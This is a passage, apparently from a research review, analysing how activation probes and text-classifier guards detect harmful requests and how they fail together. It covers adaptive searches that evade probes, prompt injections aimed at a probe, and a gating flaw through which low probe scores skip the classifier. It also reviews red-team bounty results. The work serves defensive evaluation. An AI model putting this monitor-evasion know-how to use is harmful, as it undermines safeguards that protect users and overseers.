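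### Training a probe on unfinished text

This probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training applies each exchange's label to all of its tokens, so the shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. This pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the opening, even though the opening is harmless.

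Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first smoothed the scores, replacing each token's raw score with the average over that token and the 15 before it, so that one odd token has little effect. (In use, the probe switches to the exponential moving average.) They then gave the positions in the text different weights in the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

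loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at position t, and y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one weights all positions nearly equally. The team set τ to 1.

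Take a text with only three positions, whose smoothed scores are −3, −3 and +4. The loss depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the team's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalise the probe for low scores at the start, where nothing harmful may have happened yet, while the team's weights almost ignore those positions. If the exchange is harmless, the +4 is a false alarm that would have cut off the response, and the team's weights penalise it about three times as heavily as equal weights do.

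The team then removed these features one at a time. A probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks. Either one alone helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones. Reading only every second or fourth layer made the probe worse, as did two alternative losses that trained it on the highest score so far.

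The 1.4% figure may be slightly optimistic because it is for the best of several probes, which the team compared on the same kind of red-teaming data that produced the figure. Because training choices have a large effect, one probe's overlap with a text classifier also may not hold for another probe.

### Why the average improved

The team next averaged the raw scores of different pairs of detectors. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement, even though that pair needs more compute.

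To explain the difference, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order from least to most suspicious and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. The paper gives these values only as bars in a chart.

Averaging the scores of two detectors catches more attacks when the scores are less correlated, as a simple model shows. In the model, each detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless chats and 5.3 for attacks. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of harmless chats, and a single detector then misses 1.4% of attacks. Averaging two such detectors narrows both curves because their random errors partly cancel, so a lower threshold still flags only 0.1% of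 harmless chats. The average misses 0.6% of attacks if the two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.8, and 0.025% if the correlation is 0.3.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. The model also assumes that the detectors are as weakly correlated on the hardest attacks as on the rest.

The team chose the weights in each average to minimise attack success on the test exchanges, which makes the reported rates somewhat too favourable. The effect is probably small, because fitting one number to thousands of exchanges leaves little room for overfitting, and equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. The team tuned the weights for the pair of text classifiers in the same way, so the tuning doesn't explain why the probe added more.

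The choice of comparison may matter more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make more correlated errors when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The two text classifiers both came from Anthropic and learned from the same kind of data, so one would expect them to agree unusually often. A probe can be less correlated with the small classifier than the other text classifier is and still be far from independent of it. Anthropic didn't include a text classifier from another company, which might also have added more than the second Anthropic classifier did.

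### Rank correlation and shared misses

According to the caption of the correlation chart, probes and text classifiers "make more independent errors" than pairs of text classifiers. But the chart compares scores across all the exchanges, while the joint bypass rate depends only on the few attacks with the lowest scores.

Suppose two detectors miss the same 100 of 7,000 attacks and rank the other 6,900 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation between their scores is then only 0.04, although every attack that evades one detector also evades the other. If the misses were independent, we would expect only one or two attacks to evade both.

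Two detectors can rank attacks almost identically even if no attack evades both. For example, if they agree on the order of 6,800 out of 7,000 attacks and each misses a different 100 of the remaining 200, their rank correlation can be above 0.999.

These are extreme cases, and in practice a lower rank correlation probably does go with fewer shared misses. The averaging experiment is stronger evidence because it counts attacks that got through. But when the average catches an attack that the text classifier missed, the probe may have given that attack a high score, or the two detectors may rarely raise the same false alarms, which lets the operator lower the threshold for everything. Only the first explanation shows that the probe recognised what the classifier missed. The team ran both detectors on the same exchanges, so it could have distinguished the two explanations by counting the exchanges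 that each detector missed and those that both missed.

### Gates can improve by removing false alarms

False alarms also explain much of an earlier result from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who tested probes in 2025 on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The probes used only the prompt to detect requests about biological weapons. The harmful test set included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions in various disguises, some of which were not in the detectors' training data. Another 2,500 prompts came from the red-teaming of Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers.

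Recall was measured across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, weighting the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% equally. On this measure, a probe with an exponential moving average did better than a text classifier that used 2% of the largest model's compute, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

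The team then used each low-compute detector as the first stage of a gate, with a classifier fine-tuned from the largest model as the second. The moving-average probe cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. A gate could slightly outperform its strongest classifier, which the team attributed to uncorrelated errors.

A weak detector can improve a strong one even if it only restricts which prompts the strong one can flag. Suppose the strong classifier alone flags 1,000 of 100,000 harmless prompts and 900 of 1,000 harmful ones. A probe with a loose threshold sends the strong classifier 10% of the harmless prompts and 99% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the two together flag 100 harmless prompts and 891 harmful ones. The operator can then lower the strong classifier's threshold until the combined system again flags 1,000 harmless prompts,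 and it may then catch more than 900 harmful ones.

This explanation requires only false alarms to be uncorrelated. A gate lets the fewest attacks through when both stages miss the same ones, so the 2025 result would be possible even if every attack that beat the strong classifier had also beaten the probe. The result is good evidence that the two detectors wrongly flag different harmless prompts, but it is almost no evidence about a veto's joint bypass rate.

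Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker who fools the first stage can hide a prompt from the second, and they suggested two changes to the basic gate. The second stage could take the first stage's score into account, as Anthropic later did by averaging. Alternatively, the first stage could decide the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases itself and pass on only the uncertain ones.

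### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a system of the second kind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper threshold. If the score is between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt using written instructions, without fine-tuning for the task. Flash was also the protected model, so the same network produced both the activations used by the probe and the second classification.

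The best cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%). Sending more inputs to Flash raised the error, so the probe's decisions were better overall than Flash's on inputs where the probe was confident. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost.

These percentages are weighted averages of several kinds of error, and the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A cascade could therefore reduce its error by removing false alarms without catching any more attacks. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the team notes that they overlap for most settings. The team found the best amount of consultation using the test data.

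Against obfuscated activations, the cascade works like an ordinary gate, because Flash never reads a prompt that scores below the lower threshold.

### Attacks that are hard for both

Although they don't report joint misses, Kramár and colleagues do give the separate miss rates for five kinds of attack. The last two columns of this table follow from those rates by the rules for independent misses and for misses that overlap as much as possible:

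| Kind of attack | Probe misses | Flash misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0.74% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 0.18% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 26.25% | 13.51% | 3.55% | 13.51% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 0.21% | 2.41% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% | 8.77% | 20.65% |

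The probe did better on known jailbreaks and on requests inside very long prompts, while Flash did better on conversations and on automated red-teaming. A veto would benefit from these different strengths. On known jailbreaks, for example, Flash missed 8.74% of all attacks and at most 2.41% could get past both detectors, so the probe would catch at least 72% of the attacks that Flash missed.

But both detectors did worst on automated red-teaming and second worst on conversations. If the five kinds of attack were equally common, the probe would miss 16.5% of attacks and Flash 11.5%. If their misses were fully independent, both would miss 1.9% of attacks. If their misses were independent only within each kind of attack, both would miss 2.7%, which is about 40% higher. The rate is higher because the same kinds of attack are hard for both detectors, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software.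 The 2.7% figure does not account for any correlation between misses within a kind of attack.

Even in the optimistic column, about one automated red-teaming attack in eleven would evade both detectors. The published rates only narrow the true share to between zero and one in five.

### Shared training data

Detectors can also fail together because they learned from overlapping examples, which makes their errors correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this is the usual problem when engineers combine classifiers. The usual remedies include resampling the data and penalising agreement during training.

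Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the data they had used for their text classifiers. The labels were scores from a separate text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations the probe read. If that classifier gives some kind of dangerous answer a low score, the probe learns to do the same. The team got similar results with the original labels, but those came from the same process, in which a language model writes examples according to a list of permitted and forbidden topics. A kind of harm that the list leaves out would be missing from both detectors' training data.

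The probe's scores differed from the small classifier's more than the extra-small classifier's did, even though the detectors shared training data. The team take this as a sign that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't use. That seems plausible, and the result at least shows that detectors trained on the same data can rank attacks differently.

The probe and Flash in the Gemini study shared less training material. The probe was trained on about 3,200 labelled prompts, while Flash had only its general training and its instructions. They could still share blind spots because both use the same network, and the study did not compare them with an unrelated model to measure this effect.

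Common data is particularly risky when it contains shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Eleven of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get many answers right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier using features of the activations identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

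Fomin then tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. It had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of training and tested on that one. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close it.

A text classifier trained on the same datasets could learn the same shortcuts, though Fomin didn't test whether probes and text classifiers make the same errors. If they do, both would look nearly perfect on a test set drawn from the same sources as the training data, which would hide the problem. Two studies took some precautions against this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic didn't let any red-teamer's data appear in both the training and test sets, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose test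 sets that all differed in some way from the training data.

### Attacks written for other safeguards

None of these precautions corrects for the fact that the red-teamers who wrote the 7,000 exchanges weren't targeting the Claude Sonnet 4 probe. The earlier red-teaming rounds that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe all targeted systems made of text classifiers. If the exchanges came from such rounds, the successful ones exploited weaknesses in how text classifiers judge text. Two text classifiers may well share those weaknesses, while a probe that nobody had attacked would look like a new source of information. The test would then overstate how independent the probe would be against people trying to fool it.

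The separation was even greater in the 2025 study, whose red-teamers didn't know about the probes. They attacked Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read the activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model.

For that study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also selected the 2,500 red-teaming prompts by keeping only those for which an output classifier had judged the model's response harmful. This excluded any attack that produced a harmful answer and also fooled the output classifier. A test of whether a probe can catch what a text classifier misses should include those attacks.

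All three collections therefore contain mostly ordinary jailbreaks, and adding a probe to a text classifier does seem to help against those. The results put no upper limit on the miss rate for inputs designed to manipulate the activations. A probe with an attack success rate of 1.4% on collected exchanges might do much worse on such inputs, as other harmfulness probes did in Bailey and colleagues' experiments.

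## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the safeguards

Two studies from 2026 come closer to an obfuscated-activation attack than Anthropic's test jailbreaks, which were written by red-teamers who weren't trying to fool a probe. Each study used an automated search to find inputs that get past a particular probe, then gave the same inputs to a text classifier. The classifiers did almost as well on these inputs as on unaltered ones, but one classifier was weak to begin with, and the other did much worse against a different search.

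### Prompt injections aimed at a probe

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to drop the role its operator gave it and follow new instructions. They told the protected model, Qwen3-4B (an open model with 4 billion parameters), to act as a customer-service agent for a fictional company.

Their probe was a linear classifier on layer 24 of the model's 36, which they picked because it had the most influence on whether the model gave in. When they replaced an activation there with the average from runs in which the model had resisted, the model switched to resisting in about nine cases out of ten.

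They compared the probe with an off-the-shelf text classifier from ProtectAI, made to detect prompt injection. For harmless inputs they wrote 100 queries that used the vocabulary of injections. On this test the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 and the text classifier 0.709. The team then ran an automated search for injections that would lower the probe's score while still controlling the model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the two detectors had these recalls:

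| Detector | Plain injections | Injections aimed at the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The search cut the probe's recall by more than half but barely affected the classifier's. All four recalls are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test on 40 injections. If the test did use 40, the classifier caught only one fewer injection after the search.

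Wen and colleagues conclude that the evasion is specific to the activations at layer 24. That seems right for the classifier they tested, since a search that had found a way to fool detectors in general would also have lowered the classifier's detection rate. But the classifier missed 37.5% of plain injections. Those it caught may have been the most blatant, and a search could lower the probe's score without making them less blatant. A better classifier would have to detect subtler signs, and the experiment can't show whether the search would have affected those.

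The low starting point also means the pair would offer limited protection. The team didn't report how many injections got past both detectors. Given the separate miss rates of 52.5% and 40%, the joint bypass rate was between 0 and 40%, or 21% if the misses were independent. The joint rate was zero before the attack, because the probe missed nothing. With a gate, in which the classifier checks only what the probe flags, at least 52.5% of the injections would get through.

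The layer-24 probe had looked very robust before an attack targeted it. In an earlier test, the team disguised the wording of injections in five ways, and the probe caught all of them. A probe on the first layer caught only 13.3% of the injections with one of the disguises. A probe can therefore pass a range of tests with altered text and still lose half its recall to a search that uses its score.

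Prompt injection also differs from getting a model to give instructions for a weapon. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless that the operator didn't want, and both detectors in this experiment judged the prompt, not the response. The experiment therefore doesn't test the argument that a text classifier should catch a harmful answer because the answer has to be readable.

### Jailbreaks aimed at a probe

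Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a larger test on requests for harmful content, using 100 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The models were Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. Both are open models with 7 billion parameters. Each was protected by seven safeguards. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checked both the prompt and the response. Two linear probes monitored a middle and an early layer, and two filters checked for unusual text. A system prompt encouraged refusals, and the last safeguard ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote.

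An automated search that knew which safeguard it faced then attacked each one separately, three times over. That gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 attacked ones. The attack lowered the probe's score by an average of 66.4 points, and the highest-scoring attacked prompt, at −10.5, was below the threshold of −5.2. A somewhat lower threshold would still have missed every attacked prompt, and the probe was already blocking 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

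Alotaibi and Ahmed then took one of the three repetitions and ran every safeguard on the prompts that the searches had aimed at the others. This table shows how often some of those prompts got a harmful answer out of Vicuna:

| Prompts aimed at | No safeguard | Behind the probe | Behind the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle-layer probe | 73% | 73% | 2% |
| The guard model | 78% | 77% | 3% |
| The unprotected model | 76% | 75% | 1% |

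The first row comes closest in these experiments to measuring joint failure under an attack on a probe. The probe blocked none of those 100 prompts, but the guard let through only 2%, so a parallel veto made of the two would also let through 2%.

The pattern holds for the whole shared set of 800 prompts from eight searches. The probe blocked 30 of them and the guard blocked 786. Only 14 got past the guard, so at most 14 could have got past both.

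Greater strictness doesn't explain why the guard made 786 blocks and the probe only 30. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to its harmful ones, 26 went unanswered with either the probe or the guard in place, including 8 that Vicuna refused by itself. On another set of harmless prompts, the guard was stricter, at 35% against 25%, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap in blocks.

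The last row of the table makes it hard to treat this as a test of attacks on activations. Prompts aimed at the unprotected model got past the probe almost every time, even though the attack didn't target the probe. The resulting activations still count as obfuscated, but the attacker didn't have to hide anything on purpose. On this model, the change in activations may be a side effect of whatever makes the jailbreak work, and the failure of a probe that breaks so easily is little evidence of how a good one would fail.

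On Llama 2 the middle-layer probe blocked far more prompts, but it added very little protection because the model would have refused most of them by itself. In one repetition the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. For those 48 behaviours the search had found no prompt that got past the probe, but the search against the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of them. The probe also blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts (64%), and most of those 514 would have failed without it.

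### The guard against other attacks

The guard's strong results all come from one kind of search. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a smaller search of a different kind, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts per behaviour. As one would expect, it did far worse against unprotected Vicuna. Against the guard it did far better:

| Safeguard | Larger search | Smaller search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
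| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The smaller search got past the guard on 22%, 17% and 19% of behaviours in its three repetitions, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Of the attempts that got past the guard, 55 succeeded only with the smaller search, 6 only with the larger one and 3 with both, so extra search effort can't explain the smaller search's better result.

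The guard seems to have done very little to stop the smaller search. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in the guard's defence that 81% of the search's attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The comparison is rough because the search produced different prompts in each case.

All 800 shared prompts came from the larger search, so it is unknown how the probe would have scored the prompts from the smaller search that beat the guard. The rate at which they would bypass both the guard and the probe could be anything from 0 to 19%. In the larger search, prompts aimed at the guard got past the probe about as often as they succeeded with no safeguard. If the same holds for the smaller search, adding the probe would barely reduce the 19% bypass rate.

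Other guard models have done even worse. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, compared two widely used guards, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, with a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. They tested each against an automated search designed to evade that kind of detector. Llama Guard missed 85% of the harmful responses, Qwen3Guard 79% and the probe 93%. The search against the probe targeted a separately trained probe rather than the one being tested, so keeping the exact probe secret didn't protect it.

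Those three figures come from different prompts, so they can't be combined into a joint bypass rate. However, the study also tested all three detectors on the same harmful responses from four sets of jailbreaks made without knowledge of the detectors. Qwen3Guard missed 77% and the probe 86% in one set, and they missed 88% and 75% in another. In both sets the two miss rates add up to 163%, so at least 63% of the responses must have got past both detectors. In the third set Qwen3Guard missed 61% and the probe 33%, so the share that got past both could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. In the fourth they missed 39% and 62%, which gives a range of 1% to 39%.

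These results are hard to reconcile with those of a guard that blocked 786 of 800 prompts. Different detection thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Aremu and colleagues set every detector to flag only 1% of harmless examples, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used their guard at its normal setting, which flags far more. Their guard also checked the prompt, where the harmful request may be easier to recognise, whereas the guards in the other study judged only the output. Llama Guard's AUROC on one set of jailbreaks was 0.41, worse than guessing, which suggests that its definition of "harmful" may have differed from the one used by the language model that labelled the responses.

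Still, the finding that an attack on a probe leaves the text classifier intact is reassuring only if the classifier already caught most attacks.

### What the correlations measure

To measure how strongly safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 behaviours the larger search succeeded on for each safeguard, then correlated these records. Each safeguard faced its own prompts, so the correlation measures whether safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours, not whether they fail on the same input.

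Among the fifteen pairs without the guard, the average correlation on Vicuna ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which at first sight looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

To check, they ran the same search three times against Vicuna with no safeguards. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. Each run succeeded on about 74 behaviours, and any two runs shared about 67 successes, compared with the 55 expected by chance. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore correlate at about 0.620. Only a correlation clearly above this baseline would suggest that two safeguards fail together because of something they share.

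No pair was clearly above the baseline. Five had higher averages, but by no more than 0.026, and the three comparisons behind the baseline (0.658, 0.637 and 0.564) varied by more than that. The two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same examples, had the highest correlation, but even their difference from the baseline was too small to be meaningful.

The baseline is so high because some behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others, whatever safeguards are in place. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in independently written programs, which fail together on difficult inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the effect in two ways. They first measured how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model and removed the part of the correlation that this could explain. The average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171,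 a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only factor the safeguards shared. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the actual value.

These percentages depend heavily on the model and the attack. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the correlation on Llama 2 and 48% with the smaller search on Vicuna. The Llama 2 baseline was unstable, with estimates of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 behaviours, so a few changes between runs had a large effect. No pair exceeded the baseline after two repetitions, but eight pairs did after the third repetition lowered it.

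These results do not settle whether a probe and a guard fail independently. Their average correlation was only 0.063, far below the baseline, but it could hardly have been high, because the guard let through 3% of behaviours and the probe 73%. At those rates, the formula Yang uses for the highest possible correlation gives 0.107.

The three repetitions gave correlations of 0.102, −0.021 and 0.107. Suppose the guard fails on three behaviours out of 100. If the probe also fails on all three, the correlation is 0.107, the maximum. If it fails on only two of them, the correlation is −0.025. One behaviour makes this much difference because a detector that blocks nearly everything gives almost the same answer every time, which leaves too little variation to measure a correlation reliably.

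Correlations on the 800 shared prompts can have the opposite problem and exaggerate a common weakness. The early-layer probe and one of the text filters had a correlation of exactly 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt. Both passed on Vicuna's own answers, so they failed on the same ones. When a probe misses nearly everything and a guard misses almost nothing, counts such as 30 and 786 are more informative than any correlation.

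### Attacks on the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the larger search against the full stack of seven safeguards. On Vicuna, it got a harmful answer in 2.3% of 300 attempts. On Llama 2, it got none in 300 attempts. They describe the Llama 2 result as no successful attack within the search's budget, not as a success rate of zero. The Vicuna stack also refused most harmless requests in the same benchmark.

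The guard seems to have provided nearly all the protection. Alone, it let through 9 of 300 attempts on Vicuna (3%). Adding six more safeguards, including both probes, reduced that to 7, a difference far too small to show that any of the six contributed. On Llama 2, the search succeeded on only 14.7% of attempts even without safeguards, and the guard alone let through 1.3%, so there was little left for the other six to stop.

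To see the other safeguards at work, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard and attacked the remaining six together:

| Six safeguards without the guard | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from separate attacks | 47% | 1.3% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% | 6.3% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% | 5.3% |

The prediction is the number of behaviours on which the search had beaten each of the six safeguards separately. The stack did worse than predicted on both models, and on Llama 2 it did no better than its best single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which is plausible because two of the six change the prompt or the way the model answers.

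But random variation in the search could produce a similar gap without any interaction. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the two probes together on Vicuna, where the separate attacks predicted a success rate of 67% and the measured rate was 75%. Neither probe alters anything, and on that model neither blocked any of the prompts aimed at it. Two runs against the unprotected model show the same gap, since each succeeds on about 74 behaviours but only about 67 succeed in both. Requiring success in two separate runs always gives a lower number than requiring it in one. With six runs the number should drop further, so an unknown part of the difference between 47% and 57% probably comes from the search failing to find prompts that existed.

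Whichever explanation is right, an operator who attacks each safeguard separately and counts the behaviours that beat all of them will get a figure that is too optimistic. The two probes together also did no better than the stronger one alone, which let through 73%.

### Graders, old models and weak probes

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to decide which answers were harmful and checked its verdicts unusually thoroughly. When they gave it the same answer repeatedly, 4.7% of pairs of verdicts disagreed on whether the attack had succeeded. Two graders from different developers agreed on 78% to 87% of a sample of Vicuna's answers, depending on the repetition. The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a replacement grader judged 167 of them harmful. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have made most of the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better than they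 were.

One author then judged 618 answers, a sample weighted heavily towards difficult cases, without seeing the automated graders' verdicts. The author counted 494 answers as harmful and the graders counted 402, so the published success rates are more likely too low than too high. Using the author's labels raised success rates by up to 6 points and lowered the baseline correlation from 0.620 to 0.594. With these labels, none of the fifteen pairs exceeded the baseline correlation.

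Errors of this size matter when comparing 57% with 47%, and they could easily change the order of the weaker safeguards, but they can't explain the difference between 73% and 2%. The most important counts are of blocked prompts, which don't depend on a grader: 89 of 100 plain prompts, none of 300 attacked prompts, and 30 against 786 on the shared set.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Vicuna and Llama 2 both date from 2023 and are very small by current standards, and Qwen3-4B is even smaller. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main model because it is easy to jailbreak, and strong safeguards fail too rarely for correlations to be measured. They acknowledge that their kind of analysis works only when defences are weak, and they know of no solution. Their experiments also cover only single prompts, not longer conversations.

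The probes also differ from deployed ones. Each probe in the stack reads one layer and scores the prompt before the model writes anything. Anthropic's probe reads all layers and keeps scoring throughout the response. It might resist attacks better, since the activations behind a harmful answer could be harder to disguise than those behind the request. Or the attacker might only need a more thorough search. The experiments on small models don't show which is true.

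### The missing test

No one in the three studies attacked a probe and a text classifier as a pair. The evidence about how the two handle the same attacked inputs comes from attacks aimed at one and then tried on the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, each as a combined system: the two text filters, the two probes, the middle-layer probe with the system prompt, and one of the filters with the majority vote. None of these pairs included the guard. Their only system with both a probe and the guard was the full stack of seven, where the guard's performance hid whatever the probes may have added.

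An attack aimed at both the probe and the guard could easily succeed more often than the 2% in the shared-prompt test. A search aimed only at the probe doesn't select for a low guard score, so most of its prompts will be poor attacks on the guard. Similarly, images aimed at He and colleagues' final-layer image detector rarely fooled their other two detectors, but an attack on all three at once succeeded.

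There is also reason to expect the pair to hold up well. On Vicuna, the larger search already evaded the probe without targeting it, so having to evade it as well would make the attack only slightly harder, and the pair should do about as well as the guard alone. The attack success rate for that search would then be around 3%. The guard alone let through 19% of the smaller search's attacks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed report that search's results only for single safeguards, not for a stack.

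## Red-teaming and operation of deployed systems

The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked protected small models from 2023. Anthropic has tested a probe and a text classifier under more realistic conditions, connecting them to a commercial model and paying people to try to bypass them. The testers found only one serious weakness. But they had only an ordinary text interface and couldn't see the probe's scores, so their results are better evidence about everyday jailbreaks than about attacks aimed at activations.

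### How Anthropic wired its production system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built the safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a gate followed by a weighted average. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

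The team ran the system as a shadow deployment on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the classifier would process about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500.

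An input that stays below the escalation threshold therefore gets through regardless of what its text contains. The probe keeps scoring throughout the response, so an attacker has to keep the running score below the threshold until the last token, which is harder than disguising the prompt alone.

The threshold is also fairly low. To avoid escalation, an attack has to score below the top 5.5% of normal traffic on the probe, and a jailbreak that only partly hides its purpose would probably score too high. However, a low threshold does little against an attack that greatly reduces the probe's score.

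The same problem occurs in a milder form for exchanges that do reach the classifier, because the probe has slightly more than half the weight. Anthropic hasn't published its thresholds, but suppose the system escalates at a probe score of −3 and refuses when the combined score, z, is above 0. An exchange with a probe score of −2 reaches the classifier, which assigns it a 90% probability of harm, or a raw score of 2.2. The combined score is −0.11, so the system allows the exchange.

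The classifier can still outweigh a probe score at the escalation threshold, but in this example it would need a raw score above 3.67, or a probability above 97.5%. The gate keeps lower probe scores out of the average, but it does so by letting those exchanges through without running the classifier on them.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers against key points drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's score. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

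In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The successful strategy, which took 30 hours to find, must therefore have worked on six or seven questions.

The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how hard it was to find a strategy that works broadly. A strategy that got answers to only five of the eight questions wouldn't count, so testers may have got many individual harmful answers. The figure therefore isn't an attack success rate of 0.0005%, and it can't be compared with the 1.4% success rate against the probe on collected jailbreaks.

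The 198,000 attempts came at an average of 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on one another or the output of scripts. Anthropic counted only queries from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out anyone using the free access for other purposes. That rule could also leave out an unusually skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal.

### Comparison with three earlier systems

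Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had run similar bounties on three earlier systems, none of which used a probe. The 95% ranges below follow from the counts if each vulnerability turned up independently of the others:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand | 95% range | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
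| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier as a gate for a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The production system has the lowest rate, but all four rates are based on a total of 21 vulnerabilities, and the ranges overlap heavily. If the production system were as vulnerable as the gate made of two text classifiers, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. A second vulnerability would have doubled its rate to 0.0101, higher than the rates of the two systems just before it. The ranges probably understate the true uncertainty, since one good tester can find several related weaknesses.

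There is better evidence that exchange classifiers helped. The three systems with exchange classifiers together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% of the time. The counts give much weaker support for the probe, which only one of the newer systems had.

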